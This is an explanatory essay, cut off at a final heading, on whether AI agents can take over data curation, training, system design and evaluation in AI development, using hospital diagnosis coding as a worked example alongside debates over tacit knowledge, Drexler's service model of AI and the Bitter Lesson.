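# Whether AI agents can automate data curation, training and system design in AI development

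## How an AI product is built, and where judgement enters

AI development turns data and computing power into a system that performs a task. Products built on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, are mostly built in the same steps. A team collects data, cleans and labels it, and decides how much of each kind to use (the mixture). It trains a base model to predict text, or takes one that someone else has trained, and then trains it further for the product's task (post-training). The team then designs the components around the model, evaluates the result, and usually goes back to make changes.

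AI companies now use AI for a growing part of this work, and experts disagree about how much of it AI can take over. The answer depends in large part on the decisions that require judgement. A programmer can write down the rule for some decisions, but others depend on a skilled person's sense of what is right, which that person often cannot state as a rule.

### Agents, and what it means to take over a step

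An agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps with tools such as a command line, a web browser or computing jobs. The software and instructions around the model that make it an agent are called its harness, or in some papers its scaffold. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent in much the same way and adds that it may also work with other agents.

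An agent that helps with a step leaves the decisions to a person, who picks the problem, reads the output and accepts or rejects it. An agent that takes over a step receives a goal and returns a finished result, making the choices in between, including when to stop. People and AI systems mix their contributions in most real workflows, so *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), deliberately does not separate the two cleanly. The distinction matters little for measuring speed but more for questions about judgement, because a tool can save an expert hours every day without ever making the decision that requires the expert.

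### Knowledge that experts cannot write down

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, called such knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". It matters a great deal for automation whether nobody has written this knowledge down yet or nobody could.

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls it tacit "for no deep reason", because a group may be keeping a secret or an expert may not realise what a newcomer lacks. Somatic knowledge is what the body can do, like balancing on a bicycle, and Collins thinks people could in principle describe that too. Collective knowledge, such as the rules of a language or the sense of how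 to cycle through traffic, belongs to a society. Nobody can write it down "as far as we can foresee", though Collins allows that some genius may yet do so. In his example of a master baker, a machine can do much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge.

Collins also warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person who has them, so asking an expert will not settle which kind is involved. Somebody has to try writing the knowledge down. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) did this for maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Earlier interviews with expert tutors had produced a three-step procedure for responding to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4o, examples of real tutoring exchanges and had it infer the steps.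 Novices, in groups of 85 to 99, then responded to pupils' mistakes using one of the two lists or neither. The steps that the model inferred from the experts' behaviour closed more of the gap between novices and experts than the experts' own account did. Some of what the tutors could not explain therefore seems possible to write down. One weakness is that GPT-4o also graded the answers, although the researchers compared its grades with those of human tutors.

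### Two kinds of judgement

Domain judgement is a specialist's sense of what counts as correct, relevant or good enough in their field. Research judgement, often called research taste, is skill in choosing problems and experiments and knowing which results to trust.

Collins and Thorne (2026) describe a case of research judgement in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the orthodox design of their detectors. One of them granted that its author "knows how to write a scientific paper", but the physicists chose not to study it further because they had never heard of the journal or the author, and something in the style put them off. Collins and Thorne argue that such decisions depend on conversations within closed groups of experts, which language models cannot or do not currently access.

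AI research is an unusual case for that argument, because the closed group works at the company that trains the model. Toner and colleagues argue that frontier AI companies are well placed to collect records of how AI research is done, but may lack "last-mile" data, the real-world records that a model needs to do a particular job in another sector. Agents could therefore become good at judgement in AI research while lagging in other sectors, and a result about research taste is weak evidence about judgement in medicine or law.

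### Collecting, cleaning and labelling

Hospital billing shows where domain judgement comes in. When a patient leaves a US hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary and a professional coder turns the record into diagnosis codes, which the hospital needs to get paid. The 2027 edition of the code set, ICD-10-CM, has 74,879 entries, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*. Two federal bodies, the National Center for Health Statistics and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, publish the rules in the 121-page *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026). Suppose a company wants a system that assigns these codes.

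A medical coding product first needs past records. A script can pull every hospital stay that has both a discharge summary and a final list of codes, but a medical coder has to decide which other documents to include. CMS and NCHS tell coders to review the entire record. This matters because a coder may report a complication of surgery only if the care caused it, and the evidence for that may be in the operative report. Much of the research uses only discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from one Boston hospital, so the systems it studies learn from less than a coder would read.

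Cleaning comes next. The 2027 edition added 190 codes and removed 30, and a script can flag every retired code in the old records, as well as any code that lacks a required seventh character. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Annual Update to the Medicare Code Editor (MCE)* (2026) covers software that Medicare already uses for such checks. Notes that say "urosepsis" are harder to clean, because CMS and NCHS treat the word as too vague to code and require the coder to ask the doctor what it meant. If the record is five years old, the doctor may no longer be available, and a coder has to decide whether to keep the recorded code or discard the note.

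Labels cause more trouble than format does. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Oracle Health on a related set of billing codes, which grade the complexity of a visit to the doctor. The hospital data included the final code for each visit but not the reasoning behind it. So a medical expert recoded 117 visits, with written justifications, and disagreed with the professional coder on 65 of them, or 56%. A script can find those disagreements, but only someone who knows the work can resolve them, and with one expert against one coder it is not obvious who was right.

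### Mixture and base training

Some ICD codes appear very often, but most are rare. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how this imbalance affects a conventional classifier trained on hospital notes. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a system finds the right codes and leaves out wrong ones. The classifier scored 0.66 on codes that appeared more than 1,000 times in the training data and 0.23 on codes that appeared 100 times or fewer.

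The team therefore has to choose which notes to keep and in what proportion. A script can measure how similar two notes are and drop near-copies, much as *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) proposes, but a coder knows which near-copies to keep. If a doctor writes "probable pneumonia" when an inpatient is discharged, the coder codes pneumonia as if it were confirmed. If the same words appear after an outpatient visit, the coder records the symptoms instead. Two notes with almost the same text therefore need different codes, and a similarity script may well discard one of them. A programmer can fix the script in an afternoon once somebody points this out, but coders don't think to mention the rule because they all know it. Collins calls this relational knowledge.

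In base training, the model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Choices such as how big to make the model and how long to train it mostly call for research judgement. A script can restart a crashed run, or stop training when the error on unseen text no longer falls. The coder has a small part, which is to help the team choose among finished base models by judging whether each one understands what the codes mean. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* gives even that decision to a language model, which ranks the candidates on their grasp of code definitions. A coder would still have to check some of the rankings before anyone could rely on them.

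### Post-training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, carried out this step on hospital notes in two main stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees a note together with the recorded codes and learns to imitate the answer. The second was reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same note, a script scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely. The score is F1:

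- precision P = matching codes ÷ codes the model submitted
- recall R = matching codes ÷ codes in the record
- F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If the record contains five codes and the model submits four, three of them correct, precision (P) is 0.75, recall (R) is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. The method then subtracts the average score of the model's answers to that note and divides by the spread of those scores, so an answer's final score depends on how it compares with the model's other attempts.

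With instructions alone, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 3 out of 100 on the full set of codes in an older edition, while the best conventional classifier scored about 60. Most of the improvement that made such models competitive came from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added more.

A script can compute this reward millions of times, but F1 gives every code the same weight and ignores their order. Order matters on a hospital claim because the principal diagnosis, the condition "chiefly responsible for occasioning the admission", goes first. If a patient with HIV is admitted for a traumatic injury, the injury is listed before HIV. An answer with the right codes in the wrong order would still earn full marks. A medical coder has to work out which condition led to the admission and tell the team that the reward doesn't account for this.

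### Designing the components

The components include the model's architecture (its internal layout), the low-level code that runs it on chips, retrieval (search that fetches reference material), the tools and the harness. A script can time two versions of the low-level code and keep the faster one. Retrieval, the tools and the harness depend more on how coders work.

Motzfeldt and colleagues copied the coder's routine with four agents in a fixed order. The agents extract the evidence, search the alphabetical index, validate the codes against the hierarchy and reconcile the coding conventions. Yock and colleagues compared that system with an agent that could use nine tools in any order. On 153 notes about injuries and their causes, where one event needs several linked codes, the fixed routine scored below 0.03, while the freer agent, running on the same model, scored between 0.28 and 0.36.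 *MedDCR* (2025) automates the search for a good workflow.

The harness that Yock and colleagues built rejects any code the agent has not first found in the official reference. A script can make this check, and it is useful because it blocks invented codes. The main difficulty was choosing among the real codes. The agents found between 63,000 and 178,000 candidates per run and submitted fewer than 4% of them, and only 36–56% of the submitted codes matched the record. On the injury notes, most of the wrong codes were valid ones that the agent had looked up and verified, but that did not belong on that patient's claim. CMS and NCHS limit secondary diagnoses to conditions that affected the patient's care, for instance by requiring treatment or a longer stay, so someone has to read the record and decide which conditions qualify. These figures are rough because the models were not the newest and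 the reference labels contain errors.

Some of that skill can be built into the design. The expert at Oracle Health listed the common mistakes for each part of the decision, and Nassar and colleagues turned the lists into checks that a model runs on its own first answer. Accuracy rose by four percentage points.

### Evaluation

At the end, a script compares the system's codes with the recorded ones and reports a score. A medical coder has to judge whether a mismatch means that the system is wrong, the record is wrong, or both are acceptable. For example, when two diagnoses equally meet the definition of principal diagnosis, CMS and NCHS normally let the coder list either one first. A script that checks the order against the record would mark the other valid order as an error.

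Building a product also requires deciding what is good enough. Nassar and colleagues point out that in medical coding, systematic overcoding exposes a hospital to legal risk, while undercoding loses it money. Two systems with the same accuracy can err in opposite directions, so the accuracy score doesn't show which one would be acceptable to a hospital.

### Scientist tasks and engineer tasks

Toner and colleagues instead divide the work between the two main research jobs at frontier AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, set priorities and allocate computing power. They also design benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, find efficiency gains and build simulated environments. Their work also includes "collecting and generating datasets".

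That is a fair description of who does what inside an AI lab, and Toner and colleagues offer it as a simple breakdown of overlapping roles, but it leaves out the coder. Choosing the hospital documents, settling the 65 disputed visits and keeping both "probable pneumonia" notes would count as dataset work, and so as engineering, although an engineer could not do any of them without help. An agent that matches a good research engineer at building datasets may still need the coder as much as the engineer did.

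## The view that domain judgement stays with people

The medical coder is a recent case of an old difficulty. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers tried to put specialists' knowledge into programs called expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) uses the term for programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of a particular field. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing serious infections, held several hundred rules. One rule was roughly that if an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*.

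In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) used the term "knowledge engineers" for the people who had to get every rule in a program from a specialist, such as a doctor. They interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on real cases, and asked more questions when the specialist disagreed with the result. Feigenbaum, who led much of this research at Stanford, found that getting knowledge from specialists was the bottleneck. A specialist could often see that an answer was wrong without being able to state the rule that would correct it, and each new subject required a new set of interviews. By 1986, Bobrow and colleagues were warning of "unrealistic expectations" about the whole field.

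The MIT economist David Autor called the general problem Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper on employment. Programmers can automate a task once they can state its steps, but people do many tasks without knowing the steps, so work that relies on flexibility, judgement and common sense has been the hardest to automate. The argument is still used against AI. *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026), a notice from MIT's school of humanities, arts and social sciences, points to a Forbes article that cites Autor's research on that question.

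On this view, agents may well take over the programming in AI development, but people who know the field will still make the decisions that determine whether a product is correct.

### When specialists are missing from data work

Some of the best evidence that these decisions matter comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, a Google Research study by Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021). They interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as cancer diagnosis, crop disease, lending and wildlife protection. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana or Uganda. The researchers asked about data cascades, their term for faults in data that compound and cause harm later, and found that some took two or three years to show.

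Of the people interviewed, 92% had been through at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project. The most common cause, at 54.7%, was the physical world changing around the system, for example when the weather moves a traffic camera. Missing domain expertise came second at 43.4%, followed by conflicting incentives (32.1%) and poor documentation (20.8%).

In one of the domain cases, a team in India had a model that predicted where poachers would strike. When the team deployed it, patrollers said the locations were wrong, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Testing the model on held-back records would not have exposed the problem, because those records had the same gap. Sending patrols to the wrong places could also have moved the poaching elsewhere. In another case, an engineer working on credit assessment estimated that 10–15% of the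 past insurance decisions in the training data were wrong. Nobody could go back and correct them, and two assessors might disagree about the correction.

These are percentages of participants, not of projects or failures, and they depend on what participants remembered and how the researchers sorted the transcripts. Eight of the 14 people in the African group had a cascade from missing domain expertise, compared with four of the 16 in the US group, which suggests that money and access to specialists were factors.

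A bigger limitation for this argument is that the missing expertise may be something people can write down. Most teams in the study called in specialists only after the model had gone wrong, and Sambasivan and colleagues think the cascades were often avoidable. The patrollers knew that the record of attacks was incomplete, and they told the team once it worked with them. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, which people can describe if someone makes the effort.

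### Getting a company's data and learning what it means

Sarah Constantin, who worked at the data company Palantir in 2016 and 2017, argued in 2024 that the obstacle to applying AI to a large company's operations is the effort of preparing the data. Somebody first has to obtain the data, digitise what is still on paper, clean it and set up a place to store it. She thinks outsiders badly underestimate how much human work this takes.

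The data is often in many places. In a chip factory, each machine may keep its own records, which the team at the next machine cannot see. Constantin had heard of a major aerospace manufacturer that kept its quality tests as scans of handwritten forms, so nobody could search them for trends. Owners are also reluctant to share their data. Chip makers worry about espionage, drug companies keep trade secrets even from their own departments, and one company wanted would-be suppliers to spend more than $1 million on a secure room before it would buy from them. Some employees also fear that the new tool will replace them or make their work look bad. By Constantin's account, Palantir had at least a third of its staff visit customers' sites to set up the software and negotiate for access to data.

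Cleaning data means finding out what each field meant to the people who recorded it. Suppose two columns in a factory's records contain identical numbers. They may be copies of one sensor's output, in which case an engineer can delete one. They may also come from two sensors that happened to agree because a setting was off during that run, and deleting one would lose information that will matter later. The engineer can't tell which from the file alone and has to ask someone who knows the machine. Each new data source requires another negotiation and more questions, so the labour grows roughly in line with the number of sources.

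Much the same thing happens inside a single technology company. *math versus data* (2019), a post by an engineer at Google, describes work on mathematical models for planning the growth of the company's data centres. The engineer writes that the hard part was getting the data, which other people promised but never delivered, and that solving large optimisation problems was "far from the hardest part of the job".

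It isn't obvious that a human has to do the asking. An agent could have the same permissions as an employee and could write to the factory to ask about the two columns. A person would still have to answer, and someone would have to be willing to grant the permissions. Some banks, for example, approve access project by project so that they can hold a named person responsible, and somebody there would have to sign for the agent. Constantin found that cleaning data with the chatbots of 2024 was slower than writing a script, but expected language models to improve matters substantially. Experiments on agents that curate data are now a better guide than that trial. Constantin's argument gives good reasons to expect that AI will spread through large companies only as fast as people there agree to change how they work, but weaker reasons to think that the judgement involved is beyond a machine.

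### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. The decisions that determine whether a specialist product works require domain judgement.
2. Specialists cannot put all of that judgement into words.
3. A machine can exercise only the judgement that somebody has put into words.
4. Much of the information behind the judgement is missing from the records, or its owners will not share it.

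If the first three claims are true, some decisions have to stay with people. The fourth adds a practical obstacle that would remain even if the third were false.

There is good evidence that specialist products need domain judgement in fields like medical coding and wildlife protection, where the recorded answer may be wrong and a score computed from it will not reveal the error. The case is weaker in fields that have already written down most of their knowledge. The physicist Iulia Georgescu and the emeritus Harvard professor Venkatesh Narayanamurti argue that tacit knowledge is essential to discovery, but in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* they accept mathematics as an apparent exception, since language models have solved some of the well-known problems collected by Paul Erdős. They think this is partly because mathematics is among the most formal and best documented of the sciences.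 Much of AI engineering resembles mathematics in this respect. For example, a programmer who wants faster code for a chip can time it without needing a specialist to judge the result.

Specialists, including people who work with data for a living, seem unable to say everything they know. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites interviews by Qian and colleagues with ten dataset practitioners at one organisation. The organisation treated data quality as a priority, yet the practitioners had no shared definition of it and often judged it by looking through examples as the need arose. Georgescu and Narayanamurti distinguish knowledge that nobody bothered to record, such as the reason for a design choice, from knowledge that may never become explicit, and they say that scholars have not settled whether the second kind exists. In the tutoring experiment by Cho and colleagues,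 a language model stated useful steps that the expert tutors had left out of their own account, which suggests that the boundary between the two kinds can move.

Some companies have gone back to interviewing specialists, much as knowledge engineers did for expert systems forty years ago. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a platform that combines interviews of practitioners with their work records, because the records often omit which cues mattered and when a familiar approach stops working. The platform sorts the results into libraries for agents to use, including libraries of rules, constraints and corner cases. A language model can use loosely worded notes that an expert system could not have processed.

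### Learning from examples

The claim that a machine needs its rules in words is the weakest of the four, and most critics of the view target it. Machine learning does not require people to write out the rules. To build a program that recognises cats, a developer collects labelled photographs and repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody states what makes something look like a cat. In 2014, Autor described machine learning as an attempt to get round Polanyi's paradox by having computers infer from human examples the rules that people apply without understanding them.

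In medical coding, Wang and colleagues got most of their improvement from fine-tuning on notes paired with the recorded codes, with no explanation of how a coder had reached them. Trainee coders learn a good deal of the job in a similar way, by seeing what their seniors do with difficult records. So a skill isn't unlearnable just because it is unwritten, and the bottleneck Feigenbaum met was a limit on what interviews could extract.

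Defenders of the view can accept all this and make a more modest claim. A machine can learn unwritten judgement from examples, but only if the examples exist, the developer has access to them, and someone can recognise the good ones.

Records of expert judgement often don't exist until somebody pays for them. The tutoring data that Cho and colleagues used began as conversations between pupils and novice tutors. Earlier researchers had asked expert teachers how they would have answered the same mistakes, which produced 700 conversations with both novice and expert replies. Without that work, the language model would have had no expert behaviour to analyse, and Cho and colleagues list sufficient exposure to such behaviour as a condition for their method. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out a related gap in scientific papers, which almost never record failures and dead ends, a large part of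 what an experienced researcher knows. Still, most companies can afford to collect a few hundred expert answers, and the experts have to provide them only once for a given task, at least until the task changes.

Access to data is a separate obstacle. About 35% of the publications in Dimensions, a large scientific database, are open access. Including those from publishers that have public deals with AI companies raises the available share to a little under half. Laboratory notebooks and technical reports are even harder to find. Companies and research groups have little reason to share know-how that gives them an edge, so owning data may matter as much as being able to learn from it.

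The need to recognise good examples is the hardest of the three to get round. A model that learns from the insurance records will learn the wrong decisions along with the right ones, and it takes an assessor to tell them apart. Cho and colleagues also needed human judges, to check the grades GPT-4o gave the tutoring replies. They compared its grades with those of eight experienced tutors on 40 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the tutors' combined ratings reached 0.82 for how useful a reply was, but only 0.64 and 0.58 for how human it sounded in the two sets of conversations. Even skilled judges are therefore somewhat inconsistent, depending on what they are judging.

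Recognising a good answer is much less work than stating the rules for producing one. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt, and specialists can help supply it by marking answers or writing grading criteria. If domain judgement is needed only for this scoring, people will keep that task unless agents learn to do it too, but agents may take over most of the other work.

Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose testing part of the argument by training one model on what worked in a scientific field and another on what worked and what failed, then giving both the same benchmark. If the models did equally well, the unrecorded failures would matter less than Georgescu and Narayanamurti suppose. A test of the wider view could use the hospital records. Two agents would each build a training set using the official coding guidelines, but only one could ask a coder questions. Developers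 would train identical models on the two sets, and coders would judge the results on new patients without knowing which model produced them. If the coders saw no difference, the agent would not have needed a coder to prepare the data, but coders would still have been needed to evaluate the models.

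## The view that agents can take over every step

Supporters of full automation can agree that somebody or something has to judge a hospital's diagnosis codes, but they see that judgement as one more task for AI to learn. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI could improve AI without a single machine that rewrites itself over and over. He was replying to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described very intelligent machines designing even better ones, and to the many later writers who imagined a single self-rewriting machine.

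### AI development as a set of services

Developers devise training algorithms, build benchmarks, search for better architectures and design chips. Drexler calls these tasks "loosely coupled", and none of them requires a system that is good at everything. He therefore expected AI to take them over as separate services. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does a limited job within fixed limits on time and resources. Examples include translating a document and developing a training set, which Drexler had listed among the uses of AI in AI development.

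When one service finds a better training algorithm, developers can use it to build better versions of the others, including those that do research. The technology improves itself as a whole, although no single system does. Drexler's central argument runs as follows:

1. By assumption, advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up every human task, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research and development that people still do are human tasks.
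3. Advances in AI will therefore allow people to automate and speed up every part of AI research and development.

The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, which Drexler offers as a hypothesis. Anyone who thinks a machine cannot acquire a medical coder's judgement will reject that assumption. Still, the argument shows that someone who expects AI to take over law, medicine and accounting needs a further reason to think that people will keep doing AI research.

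### Where human goals and domain knowledge come in

Drexler still expected people to have a role, moving from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating performance. He distinguished participation, which means acting inside the research process and possibly slowing it down, from guidance, which means setting objectives and assessing results. People can also monitor the process and step in if something looks dangerous. He thought that participation was optional in basic research, such as work on algorithms, but that human guidance was "typically essential" to the value and safety of products.

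People can guide AI systems without writing a full definition of the task. Drexler's example is machine translation, where developers convey the task through training data and a scoring method and never formally specify what it means to translate a language. He also expected AI systems to learn by watching people work, and to ask for advice when a decision seemed likely to matter to someone and the system couldn't predict what that person would approve.

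Asking people questions takes less effort when many copies of a system share what they learn. If a thousand hospitals use the same medical coding agent, one human coder who explains how to code "probable pneumonia" in an outpatient's notes can correct all thousand copies at the next update. Sharing is a good way to reduce the work of collecting relational knowledge, though it still relies on the agent noticing that it should ask.

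Agents may also be able to avoid some judgements. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his more recent writing, takes from it the lesson that there may be a way around an apparent bottleneck. Old notes that say "urosepsis" are hard to code because the doctor who wrote them may have left the hospital. If a system asked the doctor while the patient was still on the ward, no coder would have to decide what to do with the note years later. It is harder to see a way around deciding how much evidence justifies a code.

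Drexler did not expect all this to happen at once. In 2019, people still had to define the range of designs that an automated search would explore. He thought that defining new ranges, inventing fundamentally new architectures and constructing tasks would depend on human insight "for some time to come".

### General methods and more computing power

Two months after Drexler's report, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave a reason to think that expert knowledge matters less than experts suppose. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computing power are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing keeps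 getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period than a typical project, general methods overtake those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

The classic case is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of moves, although its programmers had also built in a good deal of chess knowledge. Andy Matuschak's notes on *The Bitter Lesson* list Go, speech recognition and computer vision as further examples. Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand. He wanted researchers to supply only general methods that let a system discover this complexity itself.

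Sutton's examples, however, come from fields with clear scores or plentiful labelled data. The rules of chess and Go determine who won, and people have labelled huge collections of speech and images. *The Bitter Lesson* is therefore good evidence that learned skill beats written rules where examples or scores exist, but weaker evidence that computing power can make up for missing or wrong records. Making the model larger would not by itself have resolved the disagreement between the expert and the coder over the 65 visits at Oracle Health.

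### Scaling up, seeing what breaks and fixing it

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, make the same argument in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). They answer the objection that choosing what to work on matters most by arguing that "eureka" moments are rare in AI. Ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Favaro and Clark think Claude now excels at this work.

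Whether this argument covers a whole product depends on how easily developers can see what has broken. They can easily tell when a training run crashes or a model runs too slowly. But the reward that ignored the order of diagnosis codes seemed to work, because the score kept rising. Incremental progress is therefore a better argument for automating general AI engineering than for automating the work of a specialist who recognises errors that tests don't detect.

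Favaro and Clark also suggest that research taste may be "just another AI capability", which models lack at first and then acquire. They compare it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models used to do badly. The comparison is reasonable, but people have published many jokes and explanations of them, while researchers seldom publish their reasons for abandoning an experiment. AI companies could address this lack of data by training models on their own researchers' records.

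Anthropic has some direct evidence. It asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best April 2026 model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore getting better at catching mistakes, but these results aren't evidence that they choose better than researchers overall.

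Anthropic accepts that the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more data and computing power. In that case, progress would need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the transformer. Favaro and Clark think this is unlikely because every capability they can measure has kept improving. That is a fair reason to expect further progress, though skills with a clear test are easier to measure.

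### From each task to the whole

Agents that can learn every task people now do in AI development may still not be able to do all of AI development, because automating old tasks may create new ones. Drexler, however, thought the step from any task to all of them was "relatively uncontroversial".

Suppose people at a company do 100 tasks, agents take over half of the remaining tasks each year, and five new tasks appear each year. People have 55 tasks left after one year and about 33 after two, but the number eventually levels off at ten. In general, it levels off at *n/a*, where *n* is the number of new tasks each year and *a* is the share that agents take over. Even if agents took over every leftover task each year, people would still have the five newest, so automation is complete only if agents can do a new task as soon as it arises.

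Agents have already taken over part of code review, a job that automation had made much bigger. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people could not review it fast enough, so the company now has Claude read proposed changes before they go into its codebase. Anthropic estimates that such a review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. People now also have to decide how far to trust the automated reviewer.

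Drexler pictures AI services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. If a new task falls into a gap, a system that develops services can train one to fill it. If that doesn't work, a broader research system can search for a suitable architecture, training method and dataset. These fallback systems cover more tasks, but take more time, data and computing power when someone first uses them. Creating a service is itself a task, so Drexler thinks AI can automate that too. But training requires examples or a way to recognise success, and people may not have either for a new task.

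*Lossy self-improvement* (2026) argues that models are getting substantially better at every narrow task in making a leading model, but that friction will hold back the combined work, and repetition and loss will increase as developers add agents. This is mainly an argument about speed, since a company could automate everything and still progress slowly.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes that automating AI research would lead to AI that is superhuman in every field. This matters for specialist products, because agents that can run an AI laboratory would not necessarily know which diagnoses belong on a hospital claim.

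### Whether the tasks can be separated

The inference also assumes that the work can be divided cleanly. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave his own writing as a counterexample. While writing the essay, he had to keep in mind a changing overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from reading and conversations, including several with Drexler about the report. Ngo could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

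Building the medical coding system poses a similar problem. A team uses its understanding of the principal diagnosis to select notes, design the reward and review errors. Separate services would each need that understanding or some way to pass it on. If the service that reviews errors found codes in the wrong order, the service that designed the reward would have to change its work, and the one that selected the notes might have to as well.

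Ngo accepts that a capable AI may have distinct parts. He objects to having people specify what each part does and how the parts communicate, because people do not understand thinking well enough to divide it up in the best way. He also points out that humans use most of the same faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, combining them would be more efficient.

Shah, also an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning. In end-to-end training, developers train one system to go from input to final output, without dividing the problem into stages by hand. This approach had beaten more structured designs in computer vision and language processing, and Shah thought the same was happening in robotics. He expected modular systems to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated ones to replace them gradually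 as computing power, data and model capacity grew. His objection resembles Sutton's lesson that general methods eventually outperform designs built on human knowledge, which in this case is the division into services.

In reply, Drexler asked what single objective could efficiently train one system for conversation, driving and AI research, since these tasks serve different ends. He also argued that separate parts can learn from a wider range of experience. A driving system trained only on roads will encounter few children chasing balls, but a component that models human behaviour can learn about this from playgrounds. In an email that Shah published, Drexler attributed the apparent advantage of integrated agents to an "illusion of simplicity". An integrated agent still has to perform all the same functions, but they are hidden inside one opaque system.

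The dispute is partly a matter of degree, because developers can train separate components together. One commenter on Shah's post described a language model that supports several other services and learns from the errors of each. Shah broadly agreed, but expected such a system to become harder to interpret as its parts became more integrated.

If Ngo and Shah are right, a single integrated agent could do all of the work, so none of it would have to go back to people. Both expected such agents to eventually outperform collections of services. But success on isolated steps would then be poor evidence that agents can build a whole product, and one experiment that gives an agent the entire job would be more informative than several that each test a single step.

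### How Drexler's expectations have fared

Several of Drexler's expectations have held up well. AI now does a large share of AI development, although no system yet designs and builds its own successor without human help. Developers still release separate, tested versions of their models, and people increasingly set goals and judge results. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a project in which agents designed every experiment on an AI safety problem, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) also credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems when others imagined a single huge system.

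Drexler's expectation that broad abilities would come from combining narrower systems has proved much less accurate. He thought it implausible that training one system by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Shortly after his report, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early general language model, and developers now train large general models and adapt them to many uses. In 2023, Drexler accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his case against putting broad abilities in a single system.

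General models also change how quickly automation might arrive. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives a hypothetical example in which automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, so companies would start with the most profitable tasks and reach the others slowly. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, automating the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each later one costs a thousandth as much. AI could then take over many tasks in a short period. Models have gradually become more general, however, so the change may be less sudden than the example suggests.

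Some models still need specialised training, though. Wang and colleagues had to train their small general model on recorded codes before it was useful for medical coding. Drexler expected human insight to remain necessary for some time, and so far it has. In June 2026, Anthropic said people still had an advantage "for now" in choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

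## The view that agents take over only what can be scored

Some people expect agents to take over a step in AI development once its result can be checked quickly and with few resources, even if the skill involved is hard to explain. They expect people to go on choosing the goals. It is hard to explain how to choose a good research problem, and it can take months to find out whether someone chose well, but they think the delay is the greater obstacle to automation.

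### Practice against a score

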